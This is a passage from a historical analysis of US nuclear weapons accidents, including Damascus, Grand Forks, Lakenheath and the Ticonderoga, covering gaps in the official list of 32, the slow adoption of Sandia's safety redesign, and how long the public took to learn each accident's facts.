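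The officers handling the emergency did not share the public confidence. When Moser lost contact with the site, he first thought the warhead had exploded, and Childers thought the same when the sky lit up. Neither man was a warhead specialist, so their fear is weak evidence about the warhead's design. But it shows that the people deciding whether to send men back into the silo had no reliable information about the worst that could happen there.

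Mark was probably right that a nuclear explosion was very unlikely at Damascus, but Peurifoy would not have given the guarantee covering every conceivable accident.

### Which accident got the attention

The Damascus accident killed a man, and its one warhead, a W53, was several times as powerful as any weapon at Grand Forks. But the W53's core was enriched uranium, according to a passage from Schlosser's book that a reader quotes on the Encyclopedia of Arkansas page. Uranium dust is much less dangerous to inhale than the plutonium that worried Batzel, so the Grand Forks fire looks clearly worse as a contamination risk. Nobody has published a credible probability of a nuclear explosion for either accident, so it's hard to say which carried the greater risk of one.

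Damascus got more attention because people could see the accident. The explosion nearly shook a farmer's truck off the road almost two miles away and scattered debris over 400 acres, so the Air Force could not have hidden it. The danger at Grand Forks was a change of wind that did not happen, and only specialists with security clearances could explain what it would have done. The Defense Department's 1981 list of accidents includes Damascus but not Grand Forks.

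Batzel's warning was public by 1990, about two years after he gave it and nearly ten years after the fire. According to The War Zone, the disclosure was one of the pressures that led Dick Cheney, then defense secretary, to take the missiles off alert bombers that year. The newspaper account followed in 1991.

The comparison is imperfect because Grand Forks might have had more coverage in a quieter week, and because the Titan II's record of leaks and fatal accidents had already given reporters and Pryor's office reason to watch it closely. Still, the attention to Damascus did not reveal the technical risk any sooner. Reporters knew about the dropped tool and the warhead's location within days, but the public did not learn of Sandia's doubts about that warhead for 33 years, more than three times as long as it took to learn how dangerous the Grand Forks fire had been.

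## How many accidents there were: the official list of 32 and what it left out

The best-known count of American nuclear weapons accidents is the Defense Department's list of 32. The explosion at Damascus also prompted the department to draw up that list, according to Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog. Researchers from the Defense and Energy Departments went through the available records in December 1980 and January 1981, and the finished list is dated April 1981.

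"To the best of our knowledge, this list is complete," the U.S. Department of Defense wrote. It acknowledged that an early accident might have gone unreported because the services had different reporting rules at first, but thought this unlikely. The count of 32 has persisted. In 2023, Drollette recalled a writer affiliated with the federal Nuclear Emergency Support Team who insisted that there had been exactly 32 Broken Arrows.

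The Defense Atomic Support Agency's secret record, *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (1967), has about 1,000 entries for 1957 to 1967 alone. Neither that number nor the official 32 is a count of near-misses. The official list includes events that could never have caused a nuclear explosion, and the military record includes many minor incidents, such as dented tail fins. But some of the most worrying events appear only in the military record.

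### Three public lists

The Defense Department released a "Chronology of Nuclear Accident Statements" in 1968. In 1977 the Air Force released 26 accident summaries, which went much further back. The 1981 list marks events that were also in the 1968 chronology, and none of its ten accidents from before 1958 has that mark. Nine of the ten first appeared in the Air Force's release.

The 1981 list added the Damascus accident and five others. The five apparently included a bomb that a B-50 dropped over water in November 1950 and an antisubmarine weapon that the Navy lost with a patrol plane in 1959.

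Officials had meanwhile been keeping their own tallies. In 2016 The Black Vault obtained internal accident histories dated 1966, 1968 and 1971, so the oldest took 50 years to become public.

Even the published lists don't quite match. The Center for Defense Information noticed that a newspaper report on the 1968 chronology mentioned a bomb falling from a B-36 near Kirtland Air Force Base, New Mexico, in 1956. The 1981 list includes a similar accident there in May 1957. There may have been two accidents, or someone may have got the year wrong.

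### What the definition kept out

The 1981 researchers dropped two events that the department had acknowledged in 1968. According to the chronology, a Titan I missile had burned in its silo near Moses Lake, Washington, in March 1963. The researchers found that only a small retrorocket had fired by accident, without damaging the missile or its warhead. The other event was the dented warhead aboard the USS *Luce*.

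Both decisions follow from the official definition, which depends mostly on the harm done. A retrorocket also fired by accident in South Dakota in 1964, and that event is on the list because it sent the Minuteman's warhead section to the bottom of the silo. In August 1962, two retrorockets fired during a check of a Thor missile, and the crew evacuated the launch pad. The Defense Atomic Support Agency recorded that when the crew returned, they found that safety pins had held the warhead section in place. That event is not on the list. The list therefore includes only one of the three cases needed to work out how often retrorockets fire by accident.

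The list also omits an August 1965 fire in a Titan II silo at Searcy, Arkansas, even though it killed 53 people. This is presumably because no warhead was damaged. The list leaves out three transport accidents that the Atomic Energy Commission described to Joel Larus of New York University in 1966 as well. Two were train derailments, one of which injured three couriers escorting weapon components, and the third was a fire in a truck carrying a small amount of radioactive material.

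Leaving out the Grand Forks fire of 1980 is harder to justify. The flames never reached the weapons, so nothing nuclear burned, detonated or leaked. But the definition also covers an implied public hazard, and this fire would seem to qualify. The researchers did include a January 1959 fire at a Pacific base, which firefighters put out in about seven minutes. That fire fit the definition better because it damaged a bomb, though the bomb's nuclear core was neither installed nor nearby.

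At least one event seems to meet the definition but is missing from the official list. The military record describes a fire, probably in 1959, that started in a faulty heater in a storage building and spread to a stock of rocket motors. The heat burned the explosives in an atomic demolition munition, a nuclear charge for blowing up structures such as bridges. The munition was part of the war reserve, the stock meant for actual use. The entry mentions only training nuclear components, so a nuclear explosion was presumably impossible, but the definition covers the burning of "an unassembled nuclear weapon." The rocket motors were of the kind used in the Honest John, an Army missile, and the Defense Department wrote in 1981 that the Army had never had an event serious enough to include.

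### A thousand entries, most of them minor

The Defense Atomic Support Agency, which helped the armed services manage their nuclear weapons, wrote its record for commanders and others responsible for the weapons. Schlosser obtained all 225 pages through a FOIA request while working on *Command and Control*. This is the list he showed Peurifoy and Stevens.

The agency logged 183 accidents and incidents between December 1959 and August 1961, and it left 86 of them undescribed because of their "minor nature and lack of significance." Many of the others were not much more serious. Forklift drivers dropped bombs, trailers lost their wheels, and crews scraped tail fins on the doors of storage bunkers. The agency wrote that the cause and the remedy "need no discussion" in the case of a driver who dozed off and overturned a van carrying six warhead components.

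Some of the frightening entries ended harmlessly. In January 1962 lightning struck a transport plane carrying nine warheads, and observers saw a large ball of fire pass through it from nose to tail. The warheads tested normal after landing, and the crew reloaded them and flew on.

Many other entries concern training weapons, including one that Schlosser used as an example of a serious case. He told Drollette about a rocket-propelled version of the Mark 7 bomb that came off a Navy plane in the spring of 1960 fully armed, with its X-unit charged. The X-unit stores the electricity for the detonators, so a bomb is ready to fire once its X-unit is charged. But the agency labeled this weapon "Type 3", its term for training units, so it was probably not live. The entry still shows that a crew could hand over a weapon with its switch at "arm", and that the next person to pull out a cable would charge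 the X-unit.

A similar entry describes an inert Mark 6 training bomb that the crew lowered from a bomber without disconnecting its arming wires. The wires pulled out, the bomb ran through its normal firing sequence, and the current reached the detonators. The agency knew of three other accidents that had ended the same way. These accidents are good evidence of how easily people on the ground could start the sequence, but not of how a live bomb fared in a crash.

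### Live weapons

In the fall of 1961, technicians working on the warhead of a Jupiter missile detected tritium inside its case. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts a weapon's yield and is supposed to stay in a separate reservoir until the weapon is used. The reservoir's valve had opened, and gas had flowed into the pit. Six days earlier, a severe electrical storm had apparently sent a voltage surge through the missile and burned out several electronic parts. Lightning seems to have triggered one of the steps toward a full-scale nuclear explosion. The high explosive showed no sign of overheating, and nothing in the entry suggests that the detonators were about to fire. In July 1962, lightning damaged another Jupiter's nose cone, and technicians again found tritium and an activated valve.

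Schlosser points out that the official definition of a Broken Arrow excludes a lightning strike on a Jupiter missile, although such a strike was more likely to cause a nuclear explosion than dropping a bomb without a core into the ocean. His comparison is correct, because a bomb without a core can't cause a nuclear explosion.

In the other case from that fall, a ground crew unloaded four Mark 28 hydrogen bombs from a B-47 that had spent 14 days on ground alert. When technicians tested the bombs, they found an arm/safe switch at "arm". The aircraft's wiring had enough voltage on the relevant pins to turn the switch, but they never determined the exact cause. In the Goldsboro case, Parker Jones worried that a stray current might reach the switch as a bomber broke up. Here a current may have reached it on a parked aircraft with no reported damage. If that B-47 had taken off and broken up in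 flight, one of its bombs would already have had the kind of switch that held at Goldsboro set to "arm".

The fault could also come from the factory. In the spring of 1960 inspectors found four Mark 25 warheads with their arm/safe switches set to "arm" and suspected that they had been delivered that way. The agency noted that one of the four major events needed to fire the warhead had already occurred.

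None of these cases is among the official 32, because nothing burned and nobody lost a weapon. The agency used the terms "accident" and "incident" inconsistently. It called the first Jupiter case an accident, but classified the second and the armed bomb on the B-47 as incidents.

The agency counted a much broader range of events as accidents than the later official list did. By November 1961 it had recorded 60, while the official list has 14 from July 1957 to that date. Many of the 60 involved inert or training weapons. Others involved mechanical damage, as when a Regulus missile lurched forward on a submarine and hit the closed hangar doors, denting its warhead. *Newsweek* reported that President Kennedy, on taking office, was told of more than 60 nuclear weapons accidents since the Second World War. His briefers may have been using the word as the agency did, which would explain the high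 figure.

Schlosser puts the true number of serious incidents in the hundreds, "if not thousands." The record he obtained doesn't show that many, since roughly half of the entries in the period above were too minor to describe. But he also thinks people often failed to report mistakes. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, told Schlosser that on a visit to a NATO base in 1960 he saw handlers pull the arming wires out of a Mark 7 bomb as they unloaded it. A weapon designer told Schlosser about an X-unit that charged by accident at an air base in Florida and terrified the technicians working on the bomb. Such stories are believable, given the entries about training bombs, but no one can use them to work out how many incidents there were.

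### The fire at Lakenheath

Of the accidents left off the list, Schlosser finds the omission of one in England the most telling. A few days before Kennedy's inauguration in January 1961, a pilot at Lakenheath air base in Suffolk started an F-100D fighter that was on alert. The fuel tanks under its wings dropped onto the runway, burst and caught fire, and flames engulfed the Mark 28 hydrogen bomb mounted beneath the plane. Firefighters put out the fire before the bomb's high explosive could detonate. The American and British governments both denied that the accident had happened.

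An entry in the military record for that winter almost certainly describes the same fire. The Defense Atomic Support Agency didn't name the base, but the aircraft, the bomb and the cause all match. Its account is less alarming than Schlosser's. The bomb was exposed to the heat for about two minutes. Technicians found no radiation, confirmed that the cockpit controls were set to safe, and judged that the bomb had not become hot enough to activate its arming parts. They removed its high-voltage battery and stored the bomb away from other weapons. They never found out why the tanks had dropped, but to prevent a repeat, the agency listed that crews would take the ejector cartridges out of the pylons before running up an engine and that fire trucks would stand closer.

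Two minutes is short compared with the limit at another overseas base in 1958, where firefighters at a burning B-47 were allowed ten minutes before they had to retreat from the high explosive. That bomb was a different type, but if the limit for the Mark 28 was at all similar, the crew at Lakenheath had time to spare. The fire was dangerous mainly because it could have lasted longer.

Schlosser thinks the accident stayed off the list because it happened overseas, where such things are "easier to sweep under the rug." That can't be the whole reason, because the list includes several accidents at unnamed overseas bases, one of which was also Lakenheath. In July 1956 a B-47 skidded off the runway there and crashed into a storage bunker with three nuclear bombs inside, according to the Center for Defense Information. A simpler explanation is that the agency had filed the 1961 fire as an incident,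 and that the bomb did not burn.

It is still odd that the list includes the 1956 Lakenheath accident, which could not have caused a nuclear explosion because the bombs had no cores, but omits the one that involved a complete hydrogen bomb. A rule about definitions also doesn't explain why two governments would deny that there had been a fire.

### The bomb from the *Ticonderoga*

Some entries on the list were inaccurate or nearly empty. The entry for the Navy patrol plane that crashed in 1959 originally placed the crash in Puget Sound, the inlet beside Seattle. In January 1982 the Defense Department issued a corrected page that placed it in the Pacific, about 100 miles off the coast. For an accident in the Atlantic in the spring of 1968, the department wrote only that the details were classified. The Center for Defense Information took this to be the loss of the USS *Scorpion*, a submarine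 that sank with 99 men.

The most embarrassing error concerned the aircraft carrier USS *Ticonderoga*. On December 5, 1965, an A-4 attack jet carrying a nuclear bomb rolled off one of the ship's elevators and sank with its pilot. The 1981 entry didn't name the ship and wrongly placed the accident "more than 500 miles from land."

In May 1989 the environmental group Greenpeace released records showing that the carrier had been much closer to land than that. The Deseret News reported that Pentagon spokesman Dan Howard acknowledged a day later that the bomb lay 80 miles from the nearest island in Japan's Ryukyu chain and 200 miles from Okinawa. The one-megaton hydrogen bomb was in about 16,000 feet of water. Howard said that a State Department document had later changed the wording to 500 miles from the Asian mainland. "The report was not complete," he said. "There was no cover-up here."

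He may have been right, since someone could easily have shortened "the Asian mainland" to "land". But the mistake also suited the US government, because it had an agreement with Japan that restricted bringing nuclear weapons into Japanese ports. The Japanese government said it first learned of the accident from the 1981 list, 16 years after it happened. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lost H-Bomb Leaked Radioactivity but Is Harmless, U.S. Tells Japan*, the Pentagon did not say in its 1989 report to Tokyo whether the carrier had been taking the bomb to a Japanese port.

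The same report disclosed that the bomb had broken up under the water pressure and leaked radioactive material, both of which the 1981 entry left out. The Pentagon said the material would have settled quickly on the sea floor and done no harm, and that the bomb could not have detonated because its design kept it from arming in such an accident. Nobody seems to have contradicted either point, so the error about distance doesn't make the accident a nuclear near-miss. But the error does show that an outsider needed other records to check even a simple fact in the list.

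Howard added that the jet had been preparing for a training exercise, and that the military occasionally trained with real nuclear weapons. In 1981 the department had written that "nuclear weapons are never carried on training flights." Both statements could be true if the jet was not meant to leave the deck during the exercise, or if the rule was adopted after the accident. But the list includes a B-50 that crashed in Ohio in July 1950 on a training mission with a bomb aboard.

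### No explosions, but out of how many?

The best defense of the official list is that it includes 16 accidents that had no chance of causing a nuclear explosion, which officials who wanted to play down the danger could have left out. Schlosser concedes that including them might be to the Pentagon's credit, and their inclusion is reasonable evidence that the researchers applied their definition in good faith.

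The same 16 events are not useful for judging how well the safeguards prevented a nuclear explosion, and a seventeenth may not be either. In that accident, in January 1958, a B-47 burned for seven hours at an overseas base with a bomb that the official summary describes as "in strike configuration". According to the military record, the core was inside the bomb but still retracted, so a mechanism would have had to push it into place before a nuclear explosion was possible.

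How much reassurance a clean record can give depends on which events go into the count. For the 16 accidents that could have caused a nuclear explosion, the limit was about one in six, because a higher risk would have made the clean record less than 5 percent likely. The same test works for any number of events, *n*, if they were independent and equally dangerous. The highest chance per event that passes it is

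*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which for large *n* is close to 3/*n*.

| Events counted | *n* | Highest chance per event still consistent with no explosions |
|---|---|---|
| The official list | 32 | 9 percent |
| Official accidents that could have caused a nuclear explosion | 16 | 17 percent |
| The military's ten-year record | about 1,000 | 0.3 percent |

These are upper limits, so the true chance could be far below any of them. The last row seems to support the official view, because adding hundreds of events that the list left out makes the weapons look more than fifty times safer than the 16 relevant accidents alone can show.

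That would follow only if the thousand events were alike. A bomb with a bent fin had practically no chance of exploding, and a training bomb had none, so surviving hundreds of such events says almost nothing about a bomb in a burning aircraft. Suppose that 980 of the thousand carried no risk and the other 20 each had a one-in-ten chance of a nuclear explosion. The average risk would be only 0.2 percent per event, comfortably within the limit in the table. But the chance of getting through the 20 dangerous ones unharmed would be

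0.9^20 ≈ 0.12,

so a clean record would not be very surprising even though each of those 20 events was appallingly dangerous. The 0.3 percent is a limit on the average, and the average is mostly made up of forklifts and tail fins.

A longer list of accidents would not settle how large the total risk was. Multiplying each limit in the table by its number of events always gives about three. At the 5 percent level, the clean record therefore rules out a total risk so high that the country should have expected more than about three accidental nuclear explosions over the whole period. It doesn't rule out an expected total of one or two, or one very close to zero. Counting more events lowers the limit per event but not the limit on the total. To narrow the range, investigators would have to work out how close the few grave cases, such as the Jupiter warhead with tritium in its pit and the armed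 bomb on the B-47, came to a nuclear explosion.

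## Whether secrecy delayed the safety repairs

A secret accident can still lead to repairs if the engineers learn about it and someone pays for the work. Officials thought their closed system did this well enough, while critics thought secrecy got in the way. The record partly supports both views. People with clearances found and fixed some serious faults without help from the public, but they left others unfixed for many years after learning of them.

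### Repairs made behind closed doors

After Goldsboro, Sandia's analysts urged the Air Force to remove the lanyards that had pulled the pins out of both bombs. According to the National Security Archive, a program to remove them was already under way when the bomber crashed, so the accident mostly added urgency. General Power disliked the lanyards too, so few people had a reason to resist the repair.

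The second cockpit switch, the T-380, is weaker evidence of learning from Goldsboro, because the bomber in that accident already had one. The engineers had also worried about the arming controls before the accident. In the early 1960s the laboratories also developed coded locks, later called permissive action links, for weapons overseas. These locks help prevent a thief or a disobedient soldier from using a weapon, but they do little to make a bomb safer in a burning aircraft.

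A better example is a dispute over Safeguard, an Army system of nuclear-armed missiles for shooting down incoming warheads. In July 1972 the Army challenged a safety committee's negative finding, and its briefer used a looser accident limit than the one-in-a-million limit Carl Walske had set four years earlier. Walske objected and ordered a special assessment. According to Stevens, Sandia analyst Jack Hickman then found that a single electrical fault could burn open a safety switch and fire the launch circuits of the Sprint missile. The project corrected this flaw. It could not fix other weaknesses in time, so new rules barred crews from connecting the warhead until they were about to lower the missile into its silo.

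Something similar happened with the Pershing II, an Army missile for Europe. Its launch exercises ran the countdown to one second before takeoff, and Stevens feared that someone could turn an exercise into a real launch. He formally dissented from the Army's plan. According to the National Security Archive, an Army captain, John Wagner, then solved the problem with a safety device in the missile's first stage that only a coded signal could operate.

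Both missiles were still in development, so the Army needed the reviewers' approval and had a deadline to meet, whereas old bombs could stay where they were without new approval.

The civilian agency that made the weapons also acted quickly when it controlled the operation itself. A Sandia study conducted between 1973 and 1977 found that crashes on takeoff and landing were the worst hazard in moving weapons, and the agency stopped shipping them by air. By 1990 its successor, the Energy Department, flew only warheads with a less sensitive explosive, while the Defense Department still had no such policy.

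### A design that fails safe

The most important repair was a new way of designing the electrical system. The crashes at Palomares and Thule led officials to reconsider their safety standards, and in 1968 Sandia began a program to study how weapons behave in accidents. By 1972 it had a design called enhanced nuclear detonation safety. The Drell panel's 1990 report to Congress, *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, explains the principle:

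1. Engineers enclose the parts that can fire the detonators behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. The space inside is called the exclusion region.
2. Firing power can enter only through two special switches, called strong links, which engineers design to keep blocking it in a crash or fire.
3. One strong link closes only when it receives a specific coded signal, which shows that the crew means to use the weapon.
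4. The other closes only when the weapon senses the kind of motion that belongs to a real flight, such as a certain trajectory or spin.
5. Inside the barrier is a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to fire, such as a capacitor. Heat ruins it at a lower temperature than the strong links can stand, so in a fire the weapon should become a dud before its switches give way.

According to the panel, tests and analysis gave confidence that a single strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the two strong links fail independently, both would fail in fewer than one accident in a million, which meets Walske's limit.

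This design guards against the short circuit that worried Parker Jones after Goldsboro. A torn wire could easily deliver 28 volts but would be very unlikely to deliver the right code. The weak link guards against fires in which melted parts might carry current where it should not go. The calculation seems to assume an accident that doesn't resemble a flight, but the first Goldsboro bomb fell under a parachute. A similar fall might close the second strong link, leaving the coded one as the main safeguard.

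The system entered the arsenal in 1977 on a version of the B61 bomb. By 1990, only 52 percent of American nuclear weapons had it. Engineers had solved much of the problem within about four years, but the government took another 18 years to equip about half the stockpile.

### What the engineers did not hear

Some of the delay may have begun before 1968, because the armed services were slow to tell the laboratories about accidents. In a 1959 study, Sandia asked for a channel to pass on every accident report, and in 2014 the National Security Archive still could not say whether or when anyone created one. Schlosser told Drollette that when he showed Peurifoy and Stevens the military's record for 1957 to 1967, many of the events were new to them and reading it greatly upset them.

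The habit continued into the 1970s. Between 1975 and 1977 the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran a study of the stockpile and did not give Sandia the results, even though a Sandia engineer, Bill Hoagland, had worked on it full time. The study dealt mostly with preventing unauthorized use, so Sandia's accident specialists probably missed little useful information.

By 1974 Sandia had compiled a summary of electrical faults involving bombs and aircraft since 1961, including cases where the arming switch had turned. From then on, a lack of information was no longer the main obstacle to repairs. A fuller record might have persuaded Sandia's engineers to begin the redesign earlier, but it's hard to name a particular repair that would have come sooner.

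### The Fowler letter

In September 1973 Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development. By the end of the year he had decided that the weapons on aircraft posed a high safety risk, and he proposed fitting the new safety system to several older bombs.

His own colleagues were the first to turn him down. At a management meeting in February 1974, two vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, argued successfully against a retrofit. They said that it would imply Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would do more good in research. Sagan's theory that organizations protect their reputations fits this decision well. Secrecy doesn't explain it, since everyone in the room could hear the facts.

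Glenn Fowler, the vice president above Peurifoy, supported him. In April the two men briefed Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work, without result. On November 15 Fowler sent Graves a formal letter, which Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985) reprints.

Fowler explained that designers had expected most of these weapons to stay in storage bunkers except for short trips. Then the military put large numbers of them on alert. In an accident, he wrote, current might bypass a safety device through charred plastic or melted solder, and stray voltage might operate the device itself. He recommended retiring or refitting seven types of weapon over the next decade and replacing four others. Until then, Sandia wanted the secretary of defense to be told of the risk, and wanted the weapons on alert only for missions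 "absolutely required for national security reasons."

Graves did not reject the diagnosis. Two months earlier, he had suggested that future weapons should stay safe even if a faulty signal reached them. The dispute was about the thousands of weapons already in service.

To make the case, Stan Spray of Sandia showed visitors weapon parts that had been burned or crushed in tests and real accidents. His presentation became known as the Burned-Board Briefing, after a scorched circuit board. Graves saw it with Donald Cotter, who chaired the Pentagon committee that dealt with the weapons laboratories. Stevens writes that both men reportedly became so angry that their comments "defied reason". Stevens also writes that the response to Fowler's letter was "mostly delaying actions" in the form of detailed safety studies.

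Stevens was hardly impartial. But the studies were more than a way of stalling, and he himself praised the technical quality of the joint review that began in May 1975, which judged every type of weapon by the same standards. The briefing also had some effect. Cotter's executive secretary, Colonel Richard Brodie, soon made the less sensitive explosive mandatory for the one new bomb in development. Brodie later joined Sandia and wrote its 1987 safety history.

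By 1990 about 5,000 people had seen the briefing, including senior officers and civilian officials. The government's delay can't have been because nobody with authority had heard the warning.

### Ten years to the first modified weapons

After the joint review, officials decided they could wait for better weapons, and Sandia's experts prepared their own studies. They marked four types of weapon as "time urgent": the B28 and B53 bombs, the Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missile and the Genie air-to-air rocket.

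In March 1979 the Defense Department accepted much of the program. Sandia started work on the B28 the next month, lost a year to funding problems, and expected to ship the first kits in April 1983. Work on the Nike Hercules went even more slowly because the Army and the Energy Department wanted different modifications. A joint study in September 1979 was meant to settle the disagreement, but the Army staff took until October 1980 to respond. Factories were also busy making new weapons, so the Energy Department planned to spread the modifications over eleven years.

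In 1985, a presidential task group under William Clark, a former national security adviser, found it "distressing" that no one had begun modifying weapons until 1984, although the technical means had existed in 1973. The group relied on a case study by Brodie, so its verdict was not entirely independent of Sandia. Five years later, the Drell panel, three physicists from outside the dispute, agreed with the group's verdict.

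The panel gave ordinary reasons for the delay. During the Cold War the military wanted the most explosive power for the least weight, and the improvement program had a limited budget and put new weapons ahead of old ones. Officials also kept expecting the old weapons to be replaced. Drell told The Seattle Times that Pentagon planners did not want to spend money replacing weapons that still worked, and that the military was proud of its safety record.

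In 1983 officials chose a conventional high explosive for the W88 warhead on the Navy's Trident II missile, because the safer kind is heavier for the same energy. Using the safer kind would have meant giving up one of the missile's eight warheads, about a tenth of its range, or some of each warhead's yield. Officials judged the safety benefit to be minor, since the Navy handled these missiles in isolated places. By 1990 the panel thought the uncertainties were greater than officials had realized. New three-dimensional computer models of explosions had shown that some accidental nuclear detonations were more likely than the older two-dimensional models had suggested. Some of the apparent delay therefore happened because officials didn't yet understand the risk, and more openness might not have changed that.

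### The missile on the alert bombers

The W69 was the warhead of the SRAM-A, the short-range missile aboard the B-52 that burned at Grand Forks in 1980. It was not one of the four urgent types, but it was on Fowler's list of seven. Its development began in January 1967, 14 months before Walske set his limits, and it entered the arsenal in 1972. The Defense Department left it out of the 1979 program while the Air Force reviewed its safety and studied a possible new missile.

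The Drell panel warned that a fire could start while crews practiced starting their engines, or that another aircraft could crash into the loaded bombers near the runway. Either accident might scatter plutonium, and the panel did not rule out a nuclear detonation.

In February 1988 Peurifoy invited the Nuclear Weapons Council, a new body that oversaw weapons for the Energy and Defense departments, to hear Sandia's concerns about older weapons, but no one replied. A month later Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the subject with the Energy Department's under secretary, who agreed it was serious and assigned it to Troy Wade, the acting head of defense programs. Wade and Robert Barker, his counterpart at the Pentagon, then exchanged letters that Stevens calls evasive. That July a review panel under the consultant Gordon Moe warned that "attention to safety has waned". Welber tried once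 more with a letter before he left in 1989, but he softened it and sent it to Wade instead of someone higher, and Wade did not answer.

The warning got past Wade and Barker partly by chance. In April 1989 Peurifoy briefed Senator John Glenn, who had stopped at Sandia while in New Mexico to help a colleague's campaign. Glenn asked whether the new energy secretary, James Watkins, knew about the problem, and said he would raise it with him. Moe was soon preparing to brief Watkins and Dick Cheney, the defense secretary, and insisted that Peurifoy come along. Peurifoy's boss refused to approve the trip, and Narath, by then Sandia's president, wanted Peurifoy at a staff meeting. Narath eventually let him make the trip.

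The warning reached President Bush in January 1990 because Watkins had insisted on including it in a safety report, but the missiles stayed on the bombers. In May the directors of the three weapons laboratories told a Senate subcommittee that the Air Force should remove the missiles, according to a Washington Post account that the Roanoke Times (1990) carried on May 24. The Air Force replied that the missile was safe and that the Joint Chiefs had approved new handling procedures the previous summer. According to Stevens, the Post's R. Jeffrey Smith reported the next day that the Pentagon had decided to keep the missile on alert.

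On June 8, 1990, Cheney ordered the missiles off the bombers until the safety studies were complete (Associated Press, *Cheney Grounds Missiles Plutonium-Hazard Study Ordered*, Roanoke Times, 1990). A joint study found in July that the missile's safety was inadequate, and in December Cheney made the peacetime ban permanent.

The order came fifteen and a half years after Fowler's letter and fifteen days after the directors' testimony appeared in the press. That timing suggests that publicity achieved what secret warnings since 1974 had not, and the Drell panel wrote that the missile came off alert "following public disclosure". But publicity may have advanced the order by only a few months. The joint study was almost finished, Cheney had already heard the argument from Moe, and the Cold War was ending, which made the missiles less important. The under secretary of energy had told the senators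 that removal was "the direction we're going". If Smith's report was right, though, the Pentagon had considered the same facts in private and decided to do nothing.

Stevens thinks it "nonsensical" to credit the laboratory directors, who seem to have been caught off guard by the senators' questions. He gives more credit to persistence, luck and a leak to the press. Moe's persistence apparently annoyed the military clients of his consulting firm. He left the firm, got a degree in artificial intelligence, and later returned as an ordinary staff member.

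Cheney's order moved the missiles without repairing them. The panel pointed out that crews might still load them in a crisis, when everyone would be under great stress and an accident could do the most harm.

### Palomares, Thule and the end of airborne alert

The history of airborne alert also suggests that publicity mattered, though again there were other causes. The Strategic Air Command tested airborne alert in the fall of 1958 by keeping armed B-52s from Loring Air Force Base in Maine continuously in the air. The National Security Archive notes that the flights protected the bombers from a surprise attack and also put them closer to their targets if the United States decided to strike first. The command continued such flights for seven years after Goldsboro.

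Several more armed bombers crashed in those years, including two overseas. The collision over Palomares in January 1966 killed seven airmen, contaminated Spanish farmland and left a hydrogen bomb in the Mediterranean, which took months to recover. Two years later a B-52 crashed on the ice of a bay near Thule, killing one crew member and breaking up all four of the plane's bombs, which scattered radioactive debris. The Danish scholar Svend Aage Christensen says that one piece of uranium, about the size of a marshal's baton, was never found by divers or search craft, but he rejects a BBC story that a whole bomb went missing.

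| Event | What the public knew at the time | What happened to the risky practice |
|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, 1961 | The crash and the bombs, but not official proof about the switch | Airborne alert continued for seven years |
| Palomares, 1966 | The crash, the contamination and the missing bomb | Airborne alert continued for two years |
| Thule, 1968 | The crash and the contamination | Airborne alert ended that year |
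| Grand Forks, 1980 | The fire, but not the plutonium risk | SRAM-A missiles stayed on alert for almost ten years |

Airborne alert ended shortly after the accidents at Palomares and Thule, which caused visible contamination. According to an unsigned 1975 paper on modernizing the arsenal, which Sandia National Laboratories reprinted, the flights stopped because of those accidents. The two accidents with a hidden danger led to much less change.

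Publicity alone does not explain why the flights ended, because the Defense Department also cited cost and the arrival of long-range missiles. The country had few such missiles in 1961, so the military would have had a much stronger argument for continuing the flights then, even if the public had been given a frank account of the Goldsboro switch. The Palomares accident was widely publicized and did not stop the flights by itself. Both Palomares and Thule involved foreign territory and an expensive cleanup, so diplomatic trouble may have mattered as much as newspaper coverage.

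Still, waiting fairly clearly led to more accidents. The Palomares and Thule bombers were both on airborne alert, and neither accident would have happened if the practice had ended after Goldsboro. The Drell panel knew of no accident since 1968 in which an American weapon had scattered plutonium. Ending the flights removed much of the danger at once, years before the first weapon with the new safety system entered service.

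### Which secrecy did the damage

Secrecy between agencies and secrecy toward the public probably caused different delays. Secrecy between agencies kept accident reports from engineers who could have used them, mostly before the mid-1970s. It may have delayed the discovery of some faults, but nobody can say by how long. After Fowler wrote his letter, the key officials knew what was wrong, and sharing more documents among themselves would not have secured the money or persuaded the Air Force to give up a weapon it wanted.

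Secrecy toward the public mattered more after that, because it let officials postpone an expensive repair without defending the decision to outsiders. Congress could have challenged the delay, but hearing the facts in secret did not always lead to prompt action. Senators heard Roger Batzel's alarming account of the Grand Forks fire at a closed hearing in 1988, but the missiles remained on alert for two more years.

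Publicity about an accident doesn't help much if people can't tell what needs fixing. National television covered the Damascus explosion in 1980, but the coverage was about leaks and a dropped socket, and it gave no one outside the laboratories a reason to ask for strong links.

The public had some influence even over secret decisions, because officials feared what would happen if a weapon went off. The 1975 paper asked its readers to imagine the effect of an accidental nuclear explosion on the alert forces, and the Energy Department's modernization plan warned that doubts about safety could lead to limits on the arsenal. Those fears gave officials a reason to make repairs, but probably a weaker one than a public debate would have, because each year without an explosion made the fears easier to put aside.

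Officials could have allowed that debate without revealing many secrets. In 1990 the public learned that a fire aboard a bomber might make its missiles explode and spread plutonium, and that the heads of all three laboratories wanted the missiles removed. Readers could understand the risk and senators could demand action without seeing circuit diagrams.

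## How long the facts took to come out, and what brought them out

The public took about ten years to learn how dangerous the Grand Forks fire had been, which was quicker than for most of these accidents. A disclosure lag is the time between an event and the day the public learned a given fact about it. Each accident has at least three:

- The fact lag ends when the public knows that an accident with a nuclear weapon has happened.
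- The gravity lag ends when someone with relevant knowledge tells the public how bad the accident was or could have been.
- The proof lag ends when documents that support such an account come out.

The table gives dates for six accidents. Each lag is the difference between two calendar years, so it can be off by almost a year.

| Accident | Fact | Gravity | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, January 1961 | Within a day | 1962 (1 year) | 2013 (52 years) |
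| Lakenheath, January 1961 | By 2013 (52 years) | By 2013 (52 years) | 2013 (52 years) |
| Ellsworth, December 1964 | 1977 (13 years) | 2017 (53 years) | 2021 (57 years) |
| *Ticonderoga*, December 1965 | 1981 (16 years) | 1989 (24 years) | 1989 (24 years) |
| Grand Forks, September 1980 | Within a day | 1990 (10 years) | 1991 (11 years) |
| Damascus, September 1980 | Within a day | 2013 (33 years) | 2013 (33 years) |

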